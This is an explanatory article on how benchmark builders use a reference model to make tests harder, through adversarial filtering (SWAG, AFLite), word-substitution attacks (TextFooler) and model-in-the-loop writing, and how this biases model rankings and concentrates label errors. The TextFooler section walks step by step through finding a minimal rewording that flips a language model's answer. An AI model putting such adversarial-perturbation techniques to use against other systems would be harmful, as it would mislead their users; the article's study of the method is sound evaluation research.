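# Adversarial filtering against a reference model: how it biases benchmarks, and what it costs in naturalness

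## How a model is used to make test questions harder

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Researchers score different models' answers against the key and treat the scores as a measure of some ability, such as reading comprehension, legal knowledge or common sense about the physical world. Once every strong model gets nearly everything right, the benchmark can no longer rank them, and someone usually builds a harder one. Since the late 2010s, many benchmark builders have done this by keeping the questions that a chosen model gets wrong, or by changing questions until it fails.

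### Why builders want harder questions

Researchers call a benchmark *saturated* when it no longer separates the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation in 60 text benchmarks. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then computes the index exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top scores get closer. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of 0.7 or above, meaning a gap smaller than about 0.6 standard errors. To keep a few enormous tests from dominating, the paper calculates the standard error for a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. This makes the standard error larger, so some of the 29 may separate models better than the index suggests. A high index also doesn't mean the task is solved, because the top models can all have similarly low scores. Still,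 a large share of the tests in common use are of little help in judging which leading model is better.

That leaves builders short of *headroom*, the gap between the best current score and the highest achievable score. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), by Nie, Williams and colleagues, noted that models had taken about 15 years to get near human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven to pass it on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, needed a harder successor within a year or so. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) justified its new expert-level test on the same grounds, noting that models had passed 90% on MMLU, a broad and widely quoted multiple-choice exam. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that releasing a harder test is still the common response when scores reach a ceiling.

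Models may score near a benchmark's ceiling because they have mastered the skill it tests, in which case saturation is good news, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. But models can also score high by using *spurious cues* (called *artifacts* in many papers), which are patterns in the data that give away the answer without requiring that skill.

The classic case comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a widely used dataset for the task, has about 570,000 such pairs, with hypotheses written by crowd workers. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan et al., 2018) showed that the workers' wording often hinted at the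 label. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the worker's contradiction was that she is *not* taking money for them, and the neutral sentence was that she is selling them to help provide for her family. Across thousands of pairs, "not" becomes a hint of contradiction and a purpose clause a hint of neutral. Using only the hypotheses, a simple classifier that counted words and word pairs labeled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

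Much stronger models still find cues of this kind in recent tests. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options without the questions for 11,990 four-option items from the exam for Ukrainian appellate judges. The model saw each item eight times, with the options in random order, and picked the official answer 38.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It got 1,419 items right on all eight tries, while random guessing would be expected to produce fewer than one. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that, on multiple-choice tests generally, scores from the options alone have risen with models that reason before answering.

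Not all of this is cheating, though. In one example from *BenchMarker* (2026), the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink on the list. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling because the other three do not degrade, and choose the can using something much closer to the knowledge the test was meant to measure. Ovcharov's exam has the same ambiguity. One item lists the acts that a child under 14 may perform alone, and a wrong option differs from the right one by a single word that the Civil Code does not use. Rejecting that option without seeing the question takes some knowledge of the code. Whether a cue is spurious depends on what the test is meant to measure, and a procedure that removes every item a model can answer easily does not take that into account.

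### Terms

The *reference model* is the model whose failures determine which questions enter a benchmark or when to stop altering a question. Papers on test construction often call it the "adversary model", and papers on altered text often call it the "target model". It can be a single system, several systems voting, or a crude classifier. The *candidate pool* is the set of questions before anyone removes or alters any.

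Benchmark builders can use a reference model to make test questions harder in three ways. In *adversarial filtering*, the builder runs the model on a pool of candidate items and keeps those that it gets wrong or that are hard for it. In *adversarial perturbation*, a program changes words or characters in an item until the model's answer becomes wrong, while the correct answer is supposed to stay the same. In *model-in-the-loop writing*, a human writer sees the model's answer to each draft and submits the drafts that it gets wrong. These methods go wrong in different ways, so it is useful to know which one a benchmark used, but discussions of "adversarial benchmarks" tend not to distinguish them.

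*Naturalness* can refer to a single item or to a whole test. An item's naturalness is how much it reads like something a person would write, and a test's is how closely its mix of items resembles the task as it occurs in practice. Filtering doesn't change the sentences it keeps, but it can leave a very odd mix, such as a reading test with almost no plain passages. Perturbation can make the sentences themselves less natural, even if the mix stays the same.

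A procedure for building a benchmark is *neutral* if it does not raise or lower one model's score relative to others for reasons unrelated to the ability tested. For example, a procedure that takes 20 points off every model's score is neutral, but one that takes 30 points off the reference model and 10 off an equally able rival is not. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) described the ideal as a test that is harder for all models, whichever one the builder used, and worried that in practice the choice might change how models rank.

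The effects of filtering depend heavily on how far models make the same mistakes. *Error overlap* is the share of one model's wrong answers that another model also gets wrong. For example, if a model misses 40 questions and a second model misses 30 of the same 40, the first model's overlap with the second is 75%. A *model family* is a group of models that share a developer, a pretrained base or much of their training data, and so tend to share errors. A *key error* is an item whose official answer is wrong or not the only defensible one. A model that answers such an item sensibly will often be marked wrong, which makes the item look hard, so a filter that keeps hard items tends to keep it.

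### Swapping out easy wrong answers: SWAG

Adversarial filtering got its name from a procedure applied to the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used it in *SWAG* to build a large test of physical common sense. Each question gave the start of a short scene and asked for the most likely continuation. In one, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano, and the options include her setting her fingers on the keys and her sitting on a bench as her sister plays with a doll.

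The real endings came from captions of consecutive moments in videos, and a language model wrote 1,023 different wrong endings for each scene. Machine-written endings have a distinctive style, so a test-taker could score well just by spotting the ending that a machine had not written. The filtering loop was meant to remove that advantage. It started with a small set of wrong endings for each scene and then ran as follows.

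1. Split the scenes at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. On the training part, train a classifier to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. On the test part, look for easy wrong endings: those to which the classifier gives a lower score than it gives the real ending.
4. For each scene, replace two easy endings with others from the 1,023 that the classifier scores higher than the ones they replace.
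5. Go back to step 1 with a fresh split, and stop when the classifier no longer gets worse.

At the end, each scene had nine wrong endings left. Every round used a fresh split because a classifier can memorise the endings it trains on, and the builders wanted endings it would misclassify in scenes it had not seen.

The reference model combined four small classifiers. One used only the lengths of the texts and their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds them. Another averaged word vectors, a third used short runs of words, and the fourth used the second sentence with all but the 100 most common words replaced by their parts of speech. Zellers and colleagues kept the classifiers weak on purpose so that they would filter on style, which should have no bearing on what happens next in a video, and would not remove endings for being physically implausible. The classifiers'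 accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance over the filtering loop, but only after the other three were added to the perplexity-based one.

Crowd workers then checked the results. For each question, a worker saw the real ending and five of the surviving generated ones, marked each as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and chose the best two. The real ending was in the top two 73.7% of the time. Those questions were added to the dataset, without any generated ending that the worker had called best or gibberish. The finished dataset had 113,000 questions with four options each. On a sample of 100 questions, the majority vote of five workers was right 88% of the time. The best model at the time scored 59%.

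The loop largely removed the simple stylistic cues. The same kind of word-counting classifier that had reached 67% on SNLI got 29% on SWAG, where chance is 25%. But a stronger network that read only the endings still scored about 43%. Zellers and colleagues said that subtle artifacts probably remained, since their filter could only remove what its classifiers could detect, and they suggested running it again as better models came along.

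### Removing predictable items: AFLite

The SWAG loop needs a large supply of spare wrong answers and retrains the classifier from scratch in each round. Sakaguchi and colleagues avoided both requirements in *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of working out what a pronoun-like gap refers to. Their algorithm, AFLite ("lightweight adversarial filtering"), removes whole items from an existing dataset. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of AFLite and tried it on several well-known datasets.

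AFLite approximates an ideal filter, which would keep the subset of at least n items whose answers a simple classifier predicts least accurately. The classifier's input for each item x is Φ(x), a list of numbers that a pretrained model computes from the item's text. For any subset S, the classifier trains on one part of S and is tested on the rest. Nobody can find the ideal subset for a real dataset, because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of items. AFLite instead removes the most predictable items a slice at a time.

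First the builder fine-tunes the pretrained model on a small share of the data (10% in the SNLI experiments) and sets that share aside for good. The fine-tuned model then computes Φ for every remaining item, once. After that only cheap classifiers need training, typically linear ones, which weigh up the numbers in Φ and add them. Each round goes like this:

1. Split the remaining items at random many times over. For each split, train a linear classifier on one part and record its predictions on the other.
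2. Give each item i a predictability score, p(i) = (predictions for i that match its label) ÷ (all predictions for i), counting only classifiers that did not train on i.
3. Rank the items by p(i). Remove the top k, as long as their scores are at or above a threshold τ.
4. Repeat, until fewer than k items reach the threshold or only n items remain.

Suppose an item is in the held-out part of ten splits and the classifiers label it correctly nine times, giving it a score of 0.9. If τ is 0.75, the item is a candidate for removal, and the filter removes it if its score is among the top k. An item they label correctly six times out of ten stays for now, but its score can change in the next round because the classifiers will train on data without the most predictable items.

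Repeated filtering made SNLI harder than a single pass did. Le Bras and colleagues tried the single pass by using one model to identify the most predictable items and removing them all at once, leaving as many items as the full procedure did. RoBERTa, a strong language model of the time, scored 72.1% after the single pass and 62.6% after the full procedure.

Unlike SWAG's classifiers, which were designed to be poor at understanding text, AFLite's Φ in the SNLI experiments came from a RoBERTa model trained on premises and hypotheses together. It could therefore reflect real understanding of the pair as well as any giveaway in the wording. A high predictability score shows that the label is easy to predict from Φ, but not whether that is due to understanding or to a giveaway.

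Builders now often use a much simpler method than either algorithm. They run some capable models once and drop the questions those models can answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests of factual accuracy, includes a part on questions that users often ask. For that part, its builders kept only the questions that none of five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) answered correctly. They chose open-weight models because the main evaluation would cover proprietary ones, and they hoped this would keep the selection unbiased. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of answering questions from a large collection of documents, began with 246 questions that models could not answer from memory. Its builders ran two agents on them, powered by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and removed the questions both got right, which left 133. For *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual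 perception, the builders first removed or rewrote questions that a reader could answer without the image, then removed those that models already solved.

Both filters make the test harder. Removing questions that a model can answer without the image gets rid of bad items for a test of vision, but removing questions that it can answer with the image may discard good ones.

### Changing words until the answer flips: TextFooler

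Perturbation starts from items that the reference model gets right. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, a program that looks for a small rewording that changes the model's answer. Given a text X, it searches for a new text X′ such that F(X′) ≠ F(X) while Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε, where F is the model's answer, Sim is a score for how close two sentences are in meaning, and ε is a minimum that the experimenter sets. The program needs no access to the model's inner workings, because it only submits text and reads back the model's answer and confidence.

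In an invented example, people have labelled the one-line review "A dull film with a clever ending" as negative, and the reference model also classifies it as negative, with 90% confidence.

The program first deletes each word in turn to find which ones most affect the model's answer. The importance of a word w is roughly F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w), the drop in confidence in the current label Y. Deleting "film" lowers the confidence from 90% to 88%, an importance of 0.02. Deleting "clever" raises it to 96%, so that word's score is negative. Deleting "dull" lowers it to 35% and changes the label to positive. When a deletion changes the label, the formula also adds the gain in confidence for the new label, here from 10% to 65%, so "dull" scores 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 and ranks first. The program leaves function words such as "a" and "with" alone, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

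Next, the program looks for substitutes for "dull". It takes up to 50 nearest neighbours from a set of word vectors designed for finding synonyms, keeps those with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and discards any with a different part of speech. Suppose "boring", "drab", "muted" and "blunt" remain. The program puts each into the sentence and uses a separate model to score the result's similarity to the original. It discards "blunt" because that sentence scores below the minimum, then runs the other three through the reference model. The model assigns a 93% probability to a negative review with "boring", 71% with "drab", and only 44% with "muted", which changes its answer to positive. The program stops there and returns "A muted film with a clever ending". If several words had flipped the answer, it would have chosen the one that kept the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If none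 had, it would have kept "drab", which lowered the probability most, and moved on to the next word in the ranking.

The program kept the negative label for the new review, but a reader might well take "muted" as neutral and the whole line as mild praise. Jin and colleagues listed three kinds of error in their outputs, all of which come from the substitution step. The new word can have the wrong sense, as when a man who "shows" the ransom money became one who "testify" it. The grammar can break ("is biking" became "is motorcycle"). The correct answer can also change. For example, "a kid is running" follows from a premise that mentions a kid, but "a girl is running" does not.

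The program was a very effective attack on the models of 2019. The accuracy of BERT, then a leading language model, fell from 86.0% to 11.5% on short movie reviews after the program changed about one word in six, and from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI. Much of the drop came from the ranking step. When the program changed the same proportion of words but picked them at random, BERT still got 68.3% of the reviews right. Because the program uses the reference model's confidence to rank words, choose among substitutes and decide when to stop, it fits its items more closely to a single model than the other methods here do.

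### Writing against a live model: Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues went back to human writers. A crowd worker received a short passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect" given the passage, and wrote a hypothesis to match. A model immediately classified the pair, and the worker saw the probability it assigned to each label. If the model was wrong, the task was done and the worker explained why it might have failed. If it was right, the worker tried again with a new hypothesis, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people then checked each hypothesis that had fooled the model. The team kept the item if both agreed with the writer's label, asked a third person to break the tie if they split, and discarded the item if the writer's label still lacked support. Writers earned a bonus for each item that passed this check.

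One passage was a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which follows from the chanting. The model answered "neutral", but both checkers agreed with the worker.

The team ran three rounds, each against a stronger opponent:

| Round | Reference model | Passages | Share of attempts that were confirmed model errors | Average tries per passage |
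|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, with round 1 data added to their training | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, with round 2 data added as well | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech transcripts, how-to guides | 8.6% | 6.4 |

In rounds 2 and 3, the system picked one of the RoBERTa models at random for each turn so that writers would not just learn the quirks of one model. Each round's test set has 1,000 to 1,200 items, all of them confirmed model errors. The round 1 model therefore scores zero on the round 1 test, regardless of its general ability.

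Feedback falls between selection and alteration. People write the sentences, which mostly read naturally, but a writer who watches a model fail will remember what worked. Nobody asked the writers for arithmetic, yet in round 1, 38% of the items that an expert examined depended on numbers, dates or quantities, far more than anyone would expect in ordinary reading.

### The case for building tests this way

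The best argument for adversarial filtering is that people cannot list all the cues. Before these methods, researchers found each cue by hand and wrote a rule or a special model to remove it. Le Bras and colleagues called this approach top-down and pointed out that it removes only the cues a designer can recognise. A filter that learns from the data does not have this limit. In a small test on artificial data where they had planted the cues, AFLite removed most of the affected points without being given a description of the cues.

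SNLI is the main example. On the full dataset, RoBERTa scored 92.6% and people scored 88.1%. AFLite cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000, and on the filtered version RoBERTa scored 62.6% and people scored 77.8%. The smaller training set alone does not explain RoBERTa's drop, since it still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 randomly chosen pairs. RoBERTa went from 4.5 points above people to 15 points below them, which is hard to reconcile with the usual reading of its original score, that it had mastered the task.

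Human accuracy also fell by ten points, a third of the model's drop, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledged that the filter may remove items that were easy for legitimate reasons. The filter also left some giveaways in place. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the hypotheses fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, still well above the roughly one third expected from guessing. Some of the model's 30-point drop must come from losing spurious cues and some from losing fair, easy questions, but the accuracy figures alone don't show how much comes from each.

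Models trained on filtered data provide better evidence that cues were involved. The team trained RoBERTa on a milder AFLite selection of 182,000 pairs, about a third of SNLI, and tested it on HANS. HANS contains many pairs that share most of their words although the second sentence does not follow from the first, so a model that relies on word overlap gets them wrong. On the three kinds of such pairs, RoBERTa scored 88%, 28% and 22% after training on all of SNLI, and 94%, 46% and 39% after training on the filtered third. The two versions scored about the same on more general diagnostic tests. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the filter had removed overlap cues in particular. However, the finding is about training data, and a selection that improves training does not necessarily make a fair test.

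Writing questions with a model in the loop has had similar results. A model trained only on the hypotheses of SNLI and a related dataset scored 72% on SNLI but between 29% and 33% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, where chance is 33%, so the old giveaways no longer worked. However, the new data had its own giveaways, because a hypothesis-only model that also trained on it scored 43% to 50%. In rounds 2 and 3, that was within three points of the same model's score when it was also given the passages. Nie and colleagues attribute the small gap to the difficulty of the test sets.

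SWAG's 113,000 questions cost $23,000, or about 20 cents each, which is less than any panel of experts would charge. The procedures can also be repeated. Nie and colleagues proposed collecting another round if models catch up. Akhtar and colleagues now also recommend periodic refreshes, along with larger tests, harder examples and adversarial data collection. Their data support adversarial collection only weakly. They found less saturation among expert-written benchmarks of comparable age and thought adversarial design might help too, but age confounds most such comparisons in their sample.

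Bowman and Dahl argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that the worries behind adversarial filtering are justified, but that benchmark builders should address them directly instead of filtering. They did not include a model's failures in their criteria for a good test, but asked that it cover the full range of relevant language, have consistent labels and enough items to detect real differences, and do something to discourage harmful biases.

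A filter also removes only the items that its reference model can answer, so other models may still be able to answer some of the rest. OfficeQA Pro reports that, by the time of writing, newer models could answer from memory some of the questions that had passed its memory check. Ovcharov measured the same effect on the judges' exam. The filter rejected any item that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly in at least five of eight tries with the question hidden, which happens by luck less than 3% of the time. On the 8,128 items that remained, Haiku's score without the questions fell to 20.4%, below chance, but GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, still scored 51.5% without them.

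## What selecting on one model's errors does to scores

The items in Ovcharov's filtered exam were selected using Haiku's answers, so Haiku would have scored low on them even if it were as good at guessing as GPT-5.6. The gap between the two models' scores therefore isn't enough to establish that GPT-5.6 is much better at exploiting giveaways, though it may be.

### One pool, four models

Suppose a builder has a candidate pool of 1,000 questions and a reference model, A, that answers 800 of them correctly. The builder keeps the 200 that A fails. On the new test A scores zero. Any other model B scores P(B correct | A wrong), the probability that B is right given that A is wrong. On the full pool it scored P(B correct), which can be a very different number. The filtered score works out as

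P(B correct | A wrong) = 1 − P(both wrong) ÷ P(A wrong)

The fraction is A's error overlap with B. The table applies the formula to three other models. A2 is a sibling of A, B is unrelated to A, and C is somewhat weaker than the rest.

| Model | Score on the pool | Failures shared with A | Score on A's 200 failures | Score on the other 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 200 | 0% | 100% |
| A2 | 80% | 150 | 25% | 94% |
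| B | 80% | 80 | 60% | 85% |
| C | 75% | 50 | 75% | 75% |

A, A2 and B tie on the pool and C comes last, but on the filtered test C comes first, 15 points ahead of B. If the builder had filtered on C instead, the test would consist of the 250 items C fails. A also fails 50 of those, so A would score 80% and C would score zero.

Ability still matters, because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer to share with A. Let L be how many times more often a model fails on A's failures than on the pool as a whole. Its filtered score is 1 − (its error rate × L), which gives 1 − 0.20 × 3.75 = 0.25 for A2, 1 − 0.20 × 2 = 0.60 for B, and 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75 for C. Even unrelated models usually have an L above 1, since some questions are hard for nearly everyone. C's L of 1 means that its errors are statistically independent of A's, which would be unusual in a real model, but C would still score higher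 than B with any L below 1.6.

A real test comes close to this example. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018), Clark, Cowhey and colleagues introduced the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a collection of 7,787 science questions from school exams. Its Challenge Set contains 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searched a large web corpus for a sentence that stated the question and an option together. The other chose the option whose words most often appear near the question's words.

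On the Challenge Set's test questions, the two programs scored 1% and 2%, above zero only because they got partial credit for ties. Random guessing scored 25%. On the remaining questions, the Easy Set, the programs scored 74% and 78%. Weighted by the size of the two sets, the search program's overall score was about 50%, yet on the Challenge Set it scored 24 points below random guessing. Filtering didn't lower the score for random guessing because a guesser's errors are unrelated to the search program's.

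The same search program with a different corpus scored 20%. That is still slightly below guessing, and Clark and colleagues suspected that the two corpora favoured some of the same wrong options. Most of the more advanced systems they tested also began by retrieving similar sentences, and they partly blamed this for those systems' poor results. TableILP, which used tables of science facts instead, scored only 36% on the Easy Set, 25 points behind a rival that retrieved sentences. On the Challenge Set, it scored 27% and the rival 24%. The rival's large lead had gone, but with a margin of error of 2.5 points either way, these scores don't show that TableILP was better.

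The same reasoning applies to live writing and perturbation, where an item also enters the test because one particular model got it wrong. These methods usually have no unfiltered test for comparison, so the size of the effect is harder to see.

### Different without being better

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl warned about cases like Model C, arguing that adversarial filtering encourages researchers to build models that are "different without being better". A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the reference model, or by making just as many errors on questions that the test leaves out. They describe how someone might exploit this deliberately, by pretraining a model only on data that the reference model never saw, so that the two models make mistakes on different questions. A lab that happens to have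 unusual training data gets the same advantage without intending to, and may sincerely report it as progress.

They also pointed out that the filter removes all the questions on skills the reference model has already mastered. Say that 300 of the 1,000 questions test the understanding of negation and that A gets all 300 right, so none of them reaches the filtered test. A later model that gets half of those 300 wrong would lose 15 points on the pool and nothing on the test. A developer who uses the filtered test to check that model would have no warning that it had become worse at negation.

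Bowman and Dahl concluded that collecting questions on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. It is not sufficient because, as they observe in a footnote, anyone can take a model that makes some errors and build a test entirely from those errors. A model that is right 99.9% of the time would score zero on such a test, just as A does at 80%.

They call adversarial filtering "not necessary" because builders can also make room to measure further progress with harder questions from another source, or with more questions. Adding questions can become very expensive, though. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same fraction of a model's errors as going from 80% to 81%, but they note that detecting it takes about a hundred times as much data. They estimate that 500,000 simple inference items with ten annotations each would cost over $1 million, even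 on optimistic assumptions about speed. This helps explain why a builder with a small budget and a strong model would rather filter.

Their argument is about what filtering can't guarantee, and it doesn't establish that any particular filtered benchmark ranks models wrongly. Whether one does depends on how much L varies between the models being compared, which has to be measured. Phang and colleagues, for instance, found that rankings changed with the choice of reference model.

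### Failures that were bad luck

So far the example has treated each question as one that a model either can or can't answer. But the same language model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next.

Suppose that A always fails 100 of the 1,000 questions, gets 200 right half the time, and always answers the other 700 correctly. It still averages 80%. One filtering run keeps the 100 questions A always fails and about half of the 200 uncertain ones, so the test again has about 200 questions. When A takes this test, it gets about 50 of the 100 uncertain questions right and scores about 25%. A hasn't improved. Its score rises from zero by regression to the mean, because the filter selected uncertain questions that A happened to miss the first time.

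The sibling A2 also scored 25%. It shared 150 failures with A, the same number a second run of A would produce on average, so a developer could release A again under a new name and report a gain of 25 points.

*Humanity's Last Exam* shows some of this effect. Its organisers rejected questions that frontier models could answer, yet models still scored above zero on the finished exam (2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1). They attributed this to noise in the models' answers, including inconsistent guessing. They chose to leave the affected questions in and warned that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

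*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) measured the rebound outside benchmark construction. It reanalysed SkillsBench, which compares how often AI agents complete tasks with and without added "skills", and picked out the cases in which skills seemed to hurt. The average loss in these cases was 56.2 points on the trials used to select them, but 9.9 points on held-out trials. Most of the apparent harm came from selecting on noise, although a real loss remained, much as the 100 hopeless questions remain in the example above.

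Leaderboards have the opposite problem, because they select models that had good luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the two models tied for first on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, owed 0.9 of their 79.2 points to luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. The reference model's score is too low if it comes from the filtering run itself, and that error can be far larger.

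Filtering also makes scores less stable for as long as the test is in use. In the example, the uncertain questions are 20% of the pool but 50% of the filtered test, which is a fifth of the pool's size. The standard deviation of A's score between runs would be about 0.7 points on the pool and 2.5 on the filtered test. Something similar may affect HellaSwag, a successor to SWAG that used stronger models for the filtering. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) compared scores between runs that differed only in their random seed, and HellaSwag stayed about twice as noisy as the floor even after correcting for average accuracy. Filters tend to keep wrong options to which a model assigns almost as much probability as the right one, and the paper attributes the extra noise on both HellaSwag and ARC's Challenge Set to such options.

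A simple way to correct the reference model's own score is to select questions on one set of runs and measure on another. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) does this to find the questions on which irrelevant text does the most damage. It splits the trials in half, picks the questions with one half and measures the damage with the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. *Phantom Gains* (2026) selects problems by how often a model solves them in 8 attempts, but takes its baseline from 128 fresh attempts.

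In the example, a fresh run would raise A's score from 0% to 25%, but this corrects only for luck. B, which is equally able, still scores 60%, and the remaining 35-point gap comes from the questions that A fails more reliably than B does.

### Failures that belong to the answer key

Questions with wrong answer keys also tend to survive the filter, so a small share of the pool can become a large share of the test. If 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and the reference model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly, it is marked wrong on 95 sound questions and all 50 with wrong keys. Of the 145 questions that survive, 34% have a wrong key, up from 5% in the pool.

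A better reference model raises the share of wrong keys. One that is right on 98% of the sound questions fails only 19 of them, so wrong keys make up 50 of the 69 questions left, or 72%. The number of wrong keys hasn't changed, but filtering with the better model removes more of the sound questions. A flawless model would score 66% on the test filtered with the weaker model and 28% on this one. A builder who sees the reference model score zero might well believe that there are 100 points of headroom.

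These figures rest on two strong assumptions. One is that nobody checks the surviving questions, although many builders do; Adversarial NLI, for example, had other people confirm each item. The other is that the reference model misses every item with a wrong key. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a formula that drops this second assumption:

θ = πc ÷ f

Here π is the share of wrong labels in the pool, f is the share of the pool that survives the filter, c is the share of wrongly labelled items that survive, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the survivors. In the first case above, θ is 0.05 × 1 ÷ 0.145. A c of 1 is too high for at least some real filters. When Guo filtered ImageNet photographs with one image classifier at a time, the median c was 0.53, so the classifiers often predicted the official label even when it was wrong. If c is 0.5, the two results in the example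 fall to 21% and 57%, still four to eleven times the rate in the pool. The share of wrong labels rises whenever the filter removes a larger fraction of the correctly labelled items than of the wrongly labelled ones, and a capable reference model does that almost by definition. With Guo's strictest filter, which kept only images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, the share of wrong labels rose from 11.1% to 61%.

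Some evidence also suggests that a stronger selecting model is more at risk. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used one model to choose items for a cheap evaluation of another. On a set of film reviews, selection failed with a 70-billion-parameter model but worked well with a 7-billion-parameter model. Of the 45 reviews whose labels the larger model under evaluation had found least probable, 75% were mislabeled.

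It would also be a mistake to blame the answer key for every item that strong models still fail. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) argues that people do this too readily with saturated benchmarks, and it found genuine model failures among the label errors.

Removing questions that A failed by bad luck can raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. If 50 of the 100 questions A always fails have wrong keys, its 200 failures consist of 100 questions on which it was unlucky, 50 with wrong keys, and 50 sound questions it can't answer. To remove the unlucky ones, the builder could run A three times and keep only the questions it fails every time. That leaves about 125 questions, of which 25 are there by bad luck. But all 50 questions with wrong keys remain, so their share of the test rises from 25% to 40%. A builder who uses repeated runs therefore also needs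 to check the answer keys.

### Models built alike fail alike

Some benchmark builders accept the conditional-probability argument but argue that it matters little in practice. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) made 23 reasoning tasks progressively harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70% on each. They reasoned that language models have similar architectures and training, so tasks that are hard for one should be hard for the others. The results mostly fit this reasoning. The best model outside that pair, o3-mini, exceeded 70% on only a handful of tasks, and most models never did.

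That supports the claim that the test is hard for everyone. For a fair comparison, models of equal ability must also fail about the same number of the questions that the reference model fails, and A2 and B do not. The ranking would survive, for example, if questions had a strict order of difficulty and every model answered all questions up to its own level and none above it. On A's 200 failures, a model that scores 90% on the pool would then score 50%, and one that scores 95% would score 75%. Every model no better than A would score zero, but no model would rank above a stronger one.

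Real errors don't form such a ladder. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. The best scored 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. On a ladder those two figures would be equal. Instead, for about 83% of the questions the best model missed, at least one other model was right. With 14 other models trying, a few of those answers would have been lucky guesses, but probably not most of them. The models differed this much even though, when several of them failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which sounds like very strong support for the reply.

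Two models can tend to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong and still be wrong on mostly different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of the subject, therefore offers benchmark builders limited reassurance. It analysed the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. But the filtered score depends on how often models fail on the same questions, which this agreement rate does not measure.

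Evidence on the overlap itself points to a family effect. *EpiLens* (2026) had two siblings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort epidemiology papers in several ways. For three of those tasks, most of the papers that Pro ever got wrong in five runs were also ones that Flash got wrong at least once. (More runs would give each model more chances to err, so these sets grow with the number of repeats.)

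Some questions are failed by every model, but they may be few, and they are not always good questions. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that 66 image classifiers all failed the same 4.7% of ImageNet test images. Guo found so many wrong labels among the images that all of a later set of 66 classifiers failed that a wrong label is one of the likelier reasons for every model to fail a question.

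The reply may become stronger with time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. If that continues, the gap between the reference model's family and other models could narrow among the leading models. For now, a filtered test is more reliable for comparing models outside that family with each other than for comparing any of them with models in it.

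Kazemi and colleagues wrote that the choice of reference models unavoidably biases the benchmark towards certain kinds of failure, and that a fair comparison between reference and non-reference models may not be possible. For example, they tried to make a logic task harder by lengthening the expressions, but this had no effect because the reference model evaluated them with Python code. They then replaced some of the symbols with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". If the reference model had not used code, they might have stopped at the longer expressions and published a task that was easy for any model that did use code.

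### Difficulty without ranking

Another defence is that a benchmark may be meant to show that a field has sound questions the best systems can't yet answer, rather than to rank systems. For that purpose, it hardly matters that A scores zero and B scores 60%.

Using a filtered test to show that a task is unsolved is reasonable, provided that the questions are sound. If 72% of the answer keys were wrong, the test would look extremely hard but show nothing about the field. Builders who want to make this claim therefore need to check their answers more strictly than those who only want to rank models. If wrong keys lower every model's score by the same amount, the ranking may still hold, but the low scores no longer show that the task is unsolved.

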